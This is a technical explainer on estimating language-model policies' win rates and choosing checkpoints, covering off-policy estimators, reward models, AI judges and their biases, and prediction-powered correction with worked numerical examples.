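The model that scores both responses at 50% predicts 40 wins for the 80 a's, which is right, and 10 wins for the 20 b's, which is four too few. Each of the four missing wins has a weight of 4, so the correction is 16/100 = 0.16, and the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.66.

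The estimator also works if the model is right but the weights are wrong. Suppose the developer mistakenly believes that the logging policy gave a and b equally often. The weights become 0.4 and 1.6, and weighting alone gives 0.38. If the model correctly predicts 50% and 70%, there is nothing to correct, so the doubly robust estimate is still 0.66.

| | Direct method | Importance weighting | Doubly robust |
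|---|---|---|---|
| Model and weights right | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Model wrong | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Weights wrong | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Both wrong | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

When both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors, so two small errors leave a very small bias. But the correction doesn't protect against chance variation in the verdicts. With 17 wins for b, even the correct model gives 0.78, because the three surplus wins still have a weight of 4 each.

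Developers can use the same correction on a leaderboard whose votes cover some match-ups more than others. If a website shows a pair mostly on coding prompts, for example, the raw votes favour the better coder. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, weight votes by how likely each pair was to receive a vote on each prompt, and combine them with predictions from any machine-learning model or AI judge. Their method gives confidence intervals for Borda scores, Bradley-Terry scores and other targets. It assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a pair receives a vote doesn't depend on which way the vote would go. This assumption fails if visitors vote mainly when an answer annoys them.

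### Long outputs and missing overlap

The example has two responses, but a language model can write vastly more. It writes a response one token, or short piece of text, at a time. The response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the importance weight is the product of the ratios between the new and old policies' token probabilities. If the new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 200-token response, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

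The weights average 1 over the logging policy's responses, so at most one response in 17,000 can have a weight this large. A file of 10,000 logs may well contain none, and then the estimate will tend to be too low. If one does appear and wins, it alone adds 1.7 to the estimate, although a win rate can't exceed 1.

A developer can cap the weights, but the estimate then reflects the new policy's behaviour less accurately. With a cap of 2 in the two-response example, the estimate falls to (10 + 28)/100 = 0.38, which makes the new policy look worse than the logging policy when it is better. Dividing by the sum of the capped weights instead of by 100 corrects most of the error in this example and gives 0.63.

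Weighting gives no information about responses the logging policy never gives. Suppose the new policy gives response a 20% of the time, b 70% and a new response c 10%. The weighted estimate is 0.59, which in effect counts c as always losing, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.69. If c is a rare but disastrous response, such as dangerous medical advice, the old logs contain no examples of it.

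Overlap is the extent to which the logging policy also gives the responses that the new policy is likely to give. Two neighbouring checkpoints may overlap enough, at least for short answers, but models from different companies usually don't. The probabilities needed to check are unavailable for many commercial models.

### Ranked lists

Bhargava and colleagues reduce the weights by using more of the information in each judgment. In their set-up, the logging policy produces an ordered list of K different responses, and a person reorders them. The policy's value is the probability that the response it put first is also the person's favourite.

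The set-based estimator assumes that the person's favourite depends on which responses are in the list but not on their order. If the logging policy put a before b and the person chose b, the person would therefore still have chosen b if the policy had put b first. The estimator scores each log by the probability that the new policy would have put the person's favourite first. It then weights the log by how likely the new policy is to produce that set of responses, in any order, relative to the logging policy.

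In the running example, every list of two contains both a and b, so the set-based weights are all 1, while standard weighting still gives a weight of 4 to lists that start with b. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, people choose b over a 70% of the time, and the new policy's value is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. With 100 logs, the set-based estimator averages 0.8 for the 70 in which the person chose b and 0.2 for the other 30, which also gives 0.62. Its standard error is 0.027, compared with 0.137 for standard weighting.

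Bhargava and colleagues first tested the estimators on synthetic problems with simulated people, seven possible responses and, by default, 3,000 logs. In each of 50 runs, they made five candidate policies by randomly changing the logging policy, then measured the share of policy pairs that each estimator put in the wrong order. The direct method was among the best when its reward model had the right form. The doubly robust version of the set-based estimator was among the best throughout, including when they added noise to the reward model's inputs. They also report that their estimators ranked policies better than the hidden rewards used in two standard training methods.

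A second test used 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses to each prompt from various language models. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, served as the logging policy and Meta's Llama 3 as the target. Bhargava and colleagues also tested mixtures of the two, which become harder to evaluate as Llama 3's share grows. For lists of more than two responses, the set-based weighting estimator had the smallest error. Standard importance weighting was the worst at every length. With lists of two, the direct method did well because most values were close to 0.5, so even a model that always predicted 0.5 would have a small error.

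This is limited evidence about new language models. Phi-3 and Llama 3 only supplied probabilities for the seven stored responses and generated none of their own, so the problem of unseen responses couldn't arise. Nectar's rankings also came from GPT-4, not from people. The test measured errors in the estimated values but didn't check whether the estimator ranked competing models correctly.

A more basic problem is that the value measures whether a policy orders its own responses as people would, not whether the responses are good. Suppose another policy always gives c or d, each of which beats the reference 95% of the time, and people have no preference between them. Its value is 0.50, lower than the new policy's 0.62, even though its win rate is 0.95 and the new policy's is 0.66. A policy that chooses between two equally terrible answers also gets 0.50. When all the candidates choose from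 the same pool of responses, as in these tests, a policy that favours better responses will tend to do well on both measures, but a developer comparing models that write their own answers can't rely on this.

### Total preference over a reference

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate total preference, the probability that a response from the new policy beats one from a reference policy. This is closer to an ordinary win rate. In their set-up, the reference policy also wrote both responses in every stored pair, so it is both the logging policy and the opponent. The policy that chooses between two terrible answers would lose by this measure, because its answers have to beat the reference policy's.

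Each stored pair counts twice, since either response can stand in for the new policy's. If Z is 1 when the first response wins, the importance-weighted estimate is the average of

½ × [w(y₁) × Z + w(y₂) × (1 − Z)].

The doubly robust version again adds a weighted correction to a model's predictions. Xu and colleagues proved that its error shrinks to zero with more data if either the preference model or the estimate of the reference policy is right. If both estimates improve fast enough as data accumulate, no standard estimator has a smaller error in large samples. The proofs require the weights to stay below a fixed limit, which is harder to meet with long responses.

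They tested the theory on writing positive film reviews, a task with a known answer. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, and the trained policy's true total preference was 0.681. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the reference policy by using the model from before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the estimator's error was much larger with both spoiled than with either one intact, and in that case it hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. With both intact, the error was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons. The experiment confirms the double protection but evaluates only one policy, so it doesn't test whether the estimator can rank several similar candidates.

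### Best-of-N policies

For one common kind of policy, a developer can calculate the weights without knowing any response's probability. A best-of-N policy samples N responses from a base model and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. Companies can use it to improve a model that they can't retrain. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the fact that a response's weight depends only on how its score ranks among the base model's responses:

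w = (Fᴺ − Gᴺ)/(F − G),

where F is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than this one and G is the share that score strictly lower. The developer can estimate both shares by sampling more responses and scoring them.

Suppose the scoring model prefers b to a, and the base model is the logging policy from the running example. With N = 2, the policy gives a only if both samples are a, which happens 64% of the time. The formula's weights are 0.64/0.8 = 0.8 for a and (1 − 0.64)/0.2 = 1.8 for b. The estimate from the 100 logs is (40 × 0.8 + 14 × 1.8)/100 = 0.572, which equals the true win rate, 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.7. With N = 7, the policy gives b 79% of the time, almost as often as the new policy does.

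The weight never exceeds N, however long the responses are, but a large N still leaves little usable data. Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems with three base models and two scoring models. For each of 3,973 prompts, they revealed whether one logged answer was correct. At N = 256, the effective sample size was only about 25.

The doubly robust estimator was nearly unbiased at that N, and its 95% confidence intervals were much narrower than those from weighting alone. But they contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the models. The direct method's intervals never contained it. Even so, with overlap this poor, the direct method's typical error was smaller in all six combinations of models, because its bias was smaller than the doubly robust estimator's noise.

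Noise in the estimates can also lead to a harmful choice of N, as it did in the mathematics tests. For one combination, the base model was most accurate with N = 1, so any extra sampling lowered accuracy. Choosing the N with the highest doubly robust estimate picked a harmful N in 73 of 100 repetitions. A stricter rule reduced this to 14 by accepting a larger N only if the confidence interval for the improvement, adjusted for the number of options, was entirely above zero.

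Schweisthal and colleagues also derive a version for win rates, but their experiments cover only correct and incorrect answers. This version needs logs in which the two responses to each prompt were drawn independently. If the opponent is the same policy that supplied the second response in each pair, the opponent's weight cancels and the formula above is enough. Arena votes don't fit this design well, because each model faces many different opponents.

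### Conversations

The agent's first reply affects what the person writes next, so a new policy would soon be in conversations the logs don't contain. The weight for a whole conversation is the product of the weights for its replies.

*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) presents ENIGMA, a method that avoids this product. For each recorded moment, ENIGMA estimates a single ratio: how often the new agent would reach that point in a conversation and give that reply, divided by how often this happens in the logs. The estimated rating is the sum of the recorded ratings weighted by these ratios, divided by the sum of the ratios.

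The ratios have to be consistent with one another. How often an agent reaches the third turn, for instance, depends on how often it reaches the second and what it writes there. ENIGMA trains one network to produce the ratios and another to detect inconsistencies among them. It needs the new agent's replies to the recorded conversations, but no new conversations and no probabilities from the logging agents. Both networks build on a pre-trained language model, which helps them apply what they learn from one moment to similar moments that are worded differently. The mathematics assumes an endless process, so Jiang and colleagues pad each conversation to the same length and link its end to the start of another.

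One test of ENIGMA used 24 agents trained to sell flight tickets. Twenty people each talked to every agent five times and scored the conversations. ENIGMA then estimated each agent's average score from the other 23 agents' conversations. Its Spearman correlation with the human scores averaged 0.94 over three types of score. The main alternative, which trains a simulated customer to talk to each agent, reached 0.63. Among only the better agents, ENIGMA's correlation was 0.87 and the simulated customer's was 0.39.

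A second test covered 29 casual chat agents, which people had rated on ten qualities, and the average correlation was 0.92. It fell to 0.52 with a tenth of the data, and also when Jiang and colleagues removed the conversations of agents similar to the one being evaluated. The high correlation therefore depends on having logs from similar agents. A developer comparing checkpoints from one training run may well have such logs, but a developer evaluating a new kind of model won't. People rated single conversations rather than comparing them, so this test doesn't require assuming a reference opponent.

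### Feedback at the end of an episode

Patients and students often can't compare two procedures side by side, since they may go through each only once. They can give a rating at the end, but it's hard to tell from one number which of several hundred steps were good.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides the final rating among the steps before applying a standard estimator. Its method, OPEHF, trains a network to assign a reward to each step. The step rewards must add up to the final rating, with later steps possibly discounted, and similar situations should get similar rewards. A second network learns which situations count as similar.

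Dividing the rating into a reward for each step can reduce noise because each reward is multiplied only by the weights up to its step. Suppose an episode has three steps, each twice as likely under the new policy, and ends with a rating of 6. Undivided, the rating contributes 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48 to the estimate. If each step gets a reward of 2, it contributes 2 × 2 + 4 × 2 + 8 × 2 = 28. A wrong division could introduce bias, and checking that the rewards add up to the rating wouldn't detect it, because many divisions have the same sum.

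Gao and colleagues tested OPEHF with four Parkinson's patients who had implanted brain stimulators. Each policy adjusted the stimulation's strength every two seconds. The final score gave half its weight to the patient's own rating and a quarter each to hand speed and tremor. For each patient, the researchers measured six policies in more than 100 minutes of clinical testing.

The policies had been trained on a written reward based on brain activity and battery use. The reward's ranking of the six policies had a Spearman correlation with the final scores of −0.6 for one patient, −0.2 for another and 0.09 for the other two. In this small group, the written reward was almost no help in finding the policy that did best by the patients' scores. OPEHF reduced the errors and improved the rankings with all four standard estimators tested. It made little difference to the regret from choosing the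 top policy, partly because clinicians had excluded risky policies and several of the rest were about equally good.

The other real-world test used a tutoring system in a university statistics course. For each of 12 problems, the system told the student to work alone, offered hints or showed the solution. The outcome was the student's improvement between two exams, so this test measured learning, not preference. Gao and colleagues used records from 1,148 students over four years to rank four policies that the course used in the fifth year.

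OPEHF with importance weighting raised the rank correlation to 0.80, from between 0.40 and 0.47, but choosing its top-ranked policy gave a regret of 0.41, compared with 0.36 for the simpler methods. The difference in regret is well within the noise. A ranking with a correlation of 0.8 can still put the top two policies in the wrong order. Only 140 students used the four policies, about 35 per policy, so the "true" order is also uncertain.

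### When stored data are enough

Fitted Q-evaluation, another common method for sequences, learns a function Q(s, a) that predicts the total reward still to come after action a in situation s. It repeatedly fits Q to the reward just received plus Q's prediction for the next situation, assuming the new policy acts from there on.

*Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2022) bounds this method's error when the data include rewards. The bound depends on how many ways the situations vary, not on the size of the raw input. A robot's camera may record a million pixels while the scene changes in only a few ways. The bound also depends on a measure of overlap that counts only the differences between policies that matter for the functions the network can learn. Two policies that give the same advice in different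 words may therefore count as close, even if their token-by-token weights are enormous.

*Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to a reward learned from comparisons. If the reward is smooth enough, meaning it doesn't change abruptly between similar situations, the guarantee is almost as good as with observed rewards. In principle, then, comparisons can replace observed rewards without requiring much more data. But a developer can't easily check whether the reward is smooth enough, and under a rule such as "never reveal a patient's name", changing a single word may change the reward abruptly.

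*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) proved that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy takes about as much data as estimating a policy's value. This is because a method that could reliably choose the better of two policies from little data could also measure a policy's value from little data. The method would first choose between the new policy and a guaranteed reward of 0.5. If it picked the policy, the next reward offered would be 0.75, and if it then picked the reward, the next would be 0.625. For a policy with a value of 0.66, five such choices narrow the value to between 0.656 and 0.688. For some problems, no method can estimate a policy's value from little data, so reliably choosing the better policy must also take a lot of data.

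In those problems, the number of recorded episodes needed grows at least in proportion to A^(H−1)/ε², where A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps and ε is the loss in value the developer will accept. With four actions and 20 steps, A^(H−1) is about 275 billion. Selection can still be easy in some cases. For example, if all the candidates are equally good, any choice is right, even though their common value may be hard to estimate. Recorded episodes that provide good coverage of what the candidates do also rule out the worst case.

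Estimates can also be poor on ordinary benchmark data. Liu and colleagues trained 90 policies on recorded Atari video games, varying the number of training steps and one other setting, so the candidates resembled a developer's checkpoints. They used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate each policy's score from five sets of recorded play. The estimates correlated too poorly with the real scores to be useful for ranking the policies. Paine and colleagues had good results with the same method on other simulated tasks, so its success depends heavily on the task and the data.

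Liu and colleagues also propose selecting policies by Bellman error, which is the gap between the value estimate at one step and the reward plus the value estimate at the next step. This method requires stricter conditions than fitted Q-evaluation but can need less data when those conditions hold. Its settings are also easier to tune, because the developer can check the error on held-out records.

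All of these selection methods used the true reward for every recorded step. Stored votes contain less information, so a ranking based on them is unlikely to be more reliable on the same task. A developer can still use old votes to choose a handful of candidates for fresh comparisons, since a mistake in their order doesn't matter if the best policy makes the shortlist. The effective sample size is worth computing first, which requires storing each response's probability along with the vote.

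## Using reward models and AI judges to choose among checkpoints

When old votes can't distinguish the candidates, a developer can generate new answers and grade them automatically. A training run may leave dozens of checkpoints, too many for people to compare, so developers usually use a reward model or an AI judge to select a few and then ask people to compare those.

### From twenty checkpoints to a shortlist

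Suppose a training run produces 20 checkpoints. The developer has each checkpoint answer the same 500 prompts, all held out from training, which gives 10,000 answers. A reward model scores each answer separately, and the developer averages the scores by checkpoint. The prompts have to be the same for all 20 because a reward model trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt learns only how those answers differ. Its scores may run higher on some prompts than on others even when the answers are no better.

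An AI judge usually compares two answers at a time. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference model takes 10,000 comparisons, and comparing all 190 pairs of checkpoints takes 95,000. Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders doubles these numbers, but it is worth doing because the order can affect the verdict. Han and Kim (2026) tested five judges this way in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, and swapping the order changed the outcome in 11% to 22% of cases. They spent about $157, or roughly 0.3 cents per verdict. At that price, comparing all pairs of checkpoints in both orders would take 190,000 verdicts and cost about $600, as much as 120 human comparisons in the 2022 BASALT evaluation.

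The developer then sends the top few checkpoints to human judges. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a person reviews only one racing agent per round, the one ranked first by a Bradley-Terry fit to the vision-language model's verdicts. The reviewer can see if this agent drives badly but can't tell whether the model rejected a better one.

Mistakes can also carry over between rounds in that system, because it stores the model's verdicts and later discards new reward functions that disagree with them before training agents on those functions. The system also compares agents after 300 epochs of training but trains the final one from scratch for 1,500, so the ranking at 300 epochs has to still hold at 1,500. The researchers report agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent. That is good evidence for the search as a whole, but it doesn't establish that the vision-language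 model ranked the agents correctly.

### Why 88% agreement can give the wrong order

Developers often choose a judge by how often it agrees with people on single pairs. Suppose people prefer checkpoint A to checkpoint B in 60% of cases. One judge errs at random in 30% of all cases. Another is biased toward B, perhaps because B writes longer answers. It picks B whenever people do, but also in a fifth of the cases where people prefer A.

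| Judge | Agreement with people | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 60% |
| Careless judge | 70% | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% |
| Biased judge | 88% | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% |

The careless judge puts A first, as people do. The biased judge agrees with people far more often and puts B first.

In general, let h be A's win rate among people, a the share of all cases that the judge wrongly gives to B, and b the share that it wrongly gives to A. Then

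agreement = 1 − a − b, and A's win rate under the judge = h − a + b.

A judge's agreement with people depends on its total number of mistakes, but its ranking of two checkpoints, A and B, depends on the difference between two kinds of mistake. Suppose people prefer A in a share h of comparisons, where h is more than 1/2. The judge picks B when people prefer A in a share a of all comparisons, and picks A when people prefer B in a share b. It reverses the order if a − b is larger than A's lead, h − 1/2. Neighbouring checkpoints have small leads, so they are easy to reverse. If people prefer A only 52% of the time, a judge that agrees with them in 97% of comparisons will still rank B first if all its mistakes favour B.

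More comparisons help only with the careless judge. Detecting a 54% win rate takes about 1,200 comparisons, up from 190 for a 60% win rate, but at 0.3 cents each they are still affordable.

### Judges tested by the rankings they produce

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measured pair agreement and ranking quality on the same data. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena on answers by 20 models. For each reward model or AI judge, they calculated the share of decisive votes it matched and the correlation between its ranking of the 20 models and the human one. Here are some of the results:

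| Reward model or judge | Pairs matched | Spearman correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard instructions | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval instructions | 65.3% | 0.85 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| Rule that prefers the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

The Skywork model matched the fewest votes of the 29 systems tested, yet its ranking was among the best. Its many mistakes must have largely cancelled out across models. The length rule matched more votes, but its mistakes all favour wordy models. New instructions can also change a judge's ranking noticeably while lowering agreement by only two points, as in the two Claude rows.

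Length affected the better judges too. GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard instructions matched 68% of all decisive votes but only 53% of those in which the shorter answer won. If a checkpoint has learned to answer briefly and people like its answers, such a judge may rank it too low.

Frick and colleagues then tested whether either measure predicts how useful a reward model is for training. Nine reward models each labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing among 16 per prompt. The researchers trained a copy of Llama on each set of labels with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes, including some on unaltered models. Pair agreement was the best predictor of a copy's score, while rank correlation had almost no predictive value. The copy trained with the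 Skywork model scored 1,173, slightly below unaltered Llama at 1,178, and the one trained with InternLM2-7B scored 1,204.

These results are compatible because a reward model can recognise that one company's answers are better on average than another's, yet be poor at choosing between two answers from the same model. The experiment covered only nine reward models, one base model and one training method, so the exact correlations could easily differ in other setups. Poor discrimination between similar answers is still a concern for developers comparing checkpoints, since checkpoints from one run resemble each other much more than the 20 Arena models do.

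As with RoboArena's policies, a high rank correlation is easier to get when the candidates vary widely. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a critique of AI judges in search-engine research, raises the same concern. In a question-answering example from *Judging the Judges* (2024), simple text matching ranked the models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, even though it agreed with people much less on individual answers.

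### Correct answers and matters of taste

Later benchmarks have made the pairwise task harder. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains, the reward model has to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The leading model averaged 84.1%, but its scores ranged from 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers to 66.3% at checking whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. A developer whose checkpoints differ mainly in how well they follow instructions would learn more from a reward model's score in that domain than from its average.

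Another domain, Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green. This matters for ranking because an arbitrary preference that recurs on every prompt always helps the same checkpoint.

The benchmark scores correlated well with results when the reward model picked the best of several answers, but were less reliable guides to results when it was used for training. Malik and colleagues found that performance could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. They warn against simply taking the reward model with the highest score.

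The leading reward model did much worse on matters of taste. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025), it matched 68.7% of human votes on creative and everyday requests. Two annotators reread 50 of these comparisons and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases. When the answers are this close, votes depend heavily on the individual user.

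Jia and colleagues responded by training reward models that take a stated criterion as input. Their rankings of models for users who want long answers and for users who want short ones were almost reversed, with a Kendall correlation of −0.83. Their reward model picked the answer favoured by the criterion 97% of the time, against 92% for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4o had written each criterion after seeing both answers, in order to favour one of them, so the 97% measures how well the reward model follows a criterion rather than how well it predicts what a person will choose.

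Two other benchmarks support the same conclusion. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used items on which people agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Of 54 AI judges, 36 gave scores that correlated strongly with human scores, and 27 of those also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In marketing, where taste matters more, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that AI judges' rankings of models typically had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 or less with human panels' rankings. Different judges also often ranked the models differently.

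### Five judges, five rankings

Han and Kim ran the most direct recent test. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons of nine models, each with a clear human vote, and had five current AI judges judge the same comparisons. The data included direct comparisons for 33 of the 36 possible model pairs, and human votes significantly favoured one model in 23 of those.

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Pairs in the wrong order, of 36 | Right, wrong and undecided on the 23 clear pairs |
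|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 22, 1, 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 22, 1, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 17, 2, 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 15, 2, 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 7, 7, 9 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 4 | 20, 1, 2 |

Kappa was low for every judge, partly because the study excluded human ties but let the judges call ties, so each tie a judge called counted as a disagreement. Two judges still ranked the models almost as people did. GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, was close to useless for ranking them.

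The two judges that matched voters best were small, cheap models rather than the larger Claude models. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. If so, Opus might be the better judge for a medical assistant, even if it is worse at predicting Arena votes. Either way, a judge's general capability is a poor guide to whether it will rank checkpoints as the intended users would.

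With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably gave the human answer on 22 of the 23 pairs. On eight of them, it took 50 or more human votes to get that answer reliably, because one person's vote is noisier than a good judge's verdict. More verdicts could not make up for a judge's poor match with human preferences. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus did not reliably give the human answer on eight pairs, and Luna did not on 16.

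Asking a second judge helped only when one of the two was bad. Haiku and Flash-Lite made the same single mistake, so checking one against the other changed nothing. Requiring Luna to agree with Haiku removed most of Luna's errors, but left conclusions for only eight of the 23 pairs. A developer without human votes can't tell whether one of the judges is bad.

The errors also varied by model family. Opus favoured Anthropic's models more than voters did and ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while people ranked it seventh. Flash-Lite favoured Google's models, but Luna, made by OpenAI, favoured Anthropic's. Checkpoints from a single run probably share most of the features that cause such biases, so the biases would largely cancel when the checkpoints are compared. The biases pose a greater risk when the shortlist also includes a model trained on another company's outputs.

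The study covered only nine models, so the rankings alone can't show whether a judge's mistakes were random or systematic. Still, the study is a strong reason to collect some human votes on the developer's own checkpoints before trusting any judge. Those votes should include close pairs, and the developer should count the judge's mistakes against each checkpoint separately.

### What the grader can observe

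A grader can also be wrong because it doesn't measure what users care about. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) scored audio models on about 16,000 test items covering 40 tasks, such as speech recognition and following instructions. They then had 776 people each hold a ten-minute conversation with one of seven models and rate it from 1 to 6. The benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the average ratings. GPT-4o-audio-preview and Qwen3-Omni tied on the benchmark at 0.575, but people rated them 4.98 and 4.21 on average. The most common complaint overall was robotic speech, which the benchmark hardly measured.

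Gan and colleagues tried to close the gap by learning a weight for each test item. With 100 well-chosen items, the weighted scores had a correlation of 0.978 with the ratings. That figure is too high, because for each test they fitted the weights to six models and then calculated the correlation over all seven. In a fairer check in their appendix, they fitted the weights to five models and predicted which of the remaining two models people would prefer. Over all 21 possible pairs, weighting raised accuracy from 82.8% to 88.3%, which is about one more pair ordered correctly. Weighting seems to help, but seven models are too few to tell how much it would help with a new one.

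The qualities that matter in software may appear only when someone uses it. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 comparisons in which people tried two AI-built websites and chose one. The researchers had an AI agent perform up to 30 actions on each site, such as clicking and typing, and gave the recording to an AI judge. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash matched 65.6% of the human choices when it saw only the code, 67.6% when it also saw a screenshot, and 69.1% when it saw the recording as well. Another judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, didn't improve.

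The 3.5-point gain is in pair agreement, not in the ranking of website-building models, so it may or may not mean a better ranking. There is some reason to expect a better one. In a separate test on games, agents that could play the game identified 71% of broken features, compared with 63% for agents that only read the code. If a checkpoint writes tidy code for pages that freeze, every fault the judge misses would bias the ranking in that checkpoint's favor.

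### Choosing from likelihoods

Some criteria avoid generating and grading new answers altogether. One uses pairs of stored answers that people have already compared. For each answer y to a prompt x, the developer calculates how much likelier the checkpoint π is to write it than the base model π₀ was before training:

gain(x, y) = log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x).

The checkpoint's score is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the larger gain. Computing it takes one pass over each stored answer and requires no sampling or judge. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, explain that DPO and related methods train on this difference in gains. They also suggest accuracy on held-out pairs as one measure of alignment, though their goal is to value sources of training data, not to pick checkpoints.

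Suppose the log-probabilities for one pair are as follows.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −40 | −35 | – |
| Checkpoint A | −38 | −36 | +2 and −1 |
| Checkpoint B | −60 | −58 | −20 and −23 |

Both checkpoints pass by the same margin of 3. The score depends only on the difference between the gains, so any change that affects both stored answers equally cancels out. But A is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, and B is about 500 million times less likely than the base model to write the preferred answer. B's probability has moved to other answers, which may be excellent or gibberish, and the score is the same either way.

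Developers also can't use the score to tell whether training helped at all, because the base model's own gains are always zero. The score is best used as a warning. If a checkpoint's accuracy on held-out pairs starts to fall, training may be going wrong, but a developer still has to read new answers to judge the checkpoint's quality.

### Choosing from training logs

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, propose a criterion that needs no held-out data. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each training question several times, and the software can log each answer's reward and probability. To score a checkpoint, the method

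1. collects the questions from the last 100 training steps;
2. measures the model's uncertainty about each question, as the average negative log-probability per token of its answers;
3. keeps the small percentage of questions with the highest uncertainty;
4. averages the rewards on those questions.

The checkpoint with the highest average wins. The idea is that most checkpoints can handle easy questions, so the hard ones separate them better.

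Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with three models of at most a billion parameters each. They trained the models on a set of school problems, then compared the method with four alternatives, including using a validation set and taking the last checkpoint. Across the twelve combinations of model and test, the method had the highest average accuracy in three and tied for the highest in three more. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. On one test, its accuracy of 7.5% was the highest, but the standard deviation was 6.1 points. The method may be a reasonable choice when validation is too expensive, but these results don't establish that it picks better checkpoints in general.

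The method also has weaknesses. It scores each checkpoint on only 24 questions, the hardest 3% of the 800 used over 100 steps at eight per step. These questions differ between checkpoints, so one checkpoint may score higher because its questions were easier. The answers come from the 100 preceding versions of the model, not from the checkpoint itself. The most serious problem is that a model has low uncertainty when it is confidently wrong, so the method leaves those failures out. The rewards in these experiments came from checking mathematical answers. If they came from a reward model instead, its biases would carry over into the ranking.

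### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Human labels can do more than test a judge. Prediction-powered inference uses them to correct its estimate. Suppose an AI judge compares checkpoints A and B on 10,000 cases and gives A 58% of the wins. On another 400 cases, randomly chosen from the same source, the developer collects both the judge's verdicts and human labels. There the judge gives A 57% and people give it 52%, so the judge overrates A by about five points. The corrected estimate is

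58% + (52% − 57%) = 53%.

The doubly robust correction in the previous section works the same way, except that it also weights the cases.

The raw figure of 58% looks precise, since its sampling error is only about one point either way, but it is biased. The correction removes the bias and adds noise from the 400 labelled cases. If H is the human label (1 if A wins, 0 if B wins), J is the judge's verdict, N is 10,000 and n is 400, then

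standard error² = Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/n.

The first term is tiny, and the second depends mostly on how often the judge and people disagree. If they agree 90% of the time, the standard error is 1.6 points and the 95% interval runs from about 49.8% to 56.2%, so the developer still can't be sure that A is better. The 400 human labels alone would give 52%, with an interval from about 47% to 57%.

If the judge disagrees with people in more than about a quarter of cases, the correction adds more noise than it removes. A common refinement is to shrink the judge's contribution by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

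estimate = 52% + λ × (58% − 57%).

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is about 0.8 when agreement is 90% and about 0.4 when it is 70%. The table shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Agreement with people | Plain correction | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 330 | 470 |
| 80% | 480 | 610 |
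| 90% | 930 | 1,050 |

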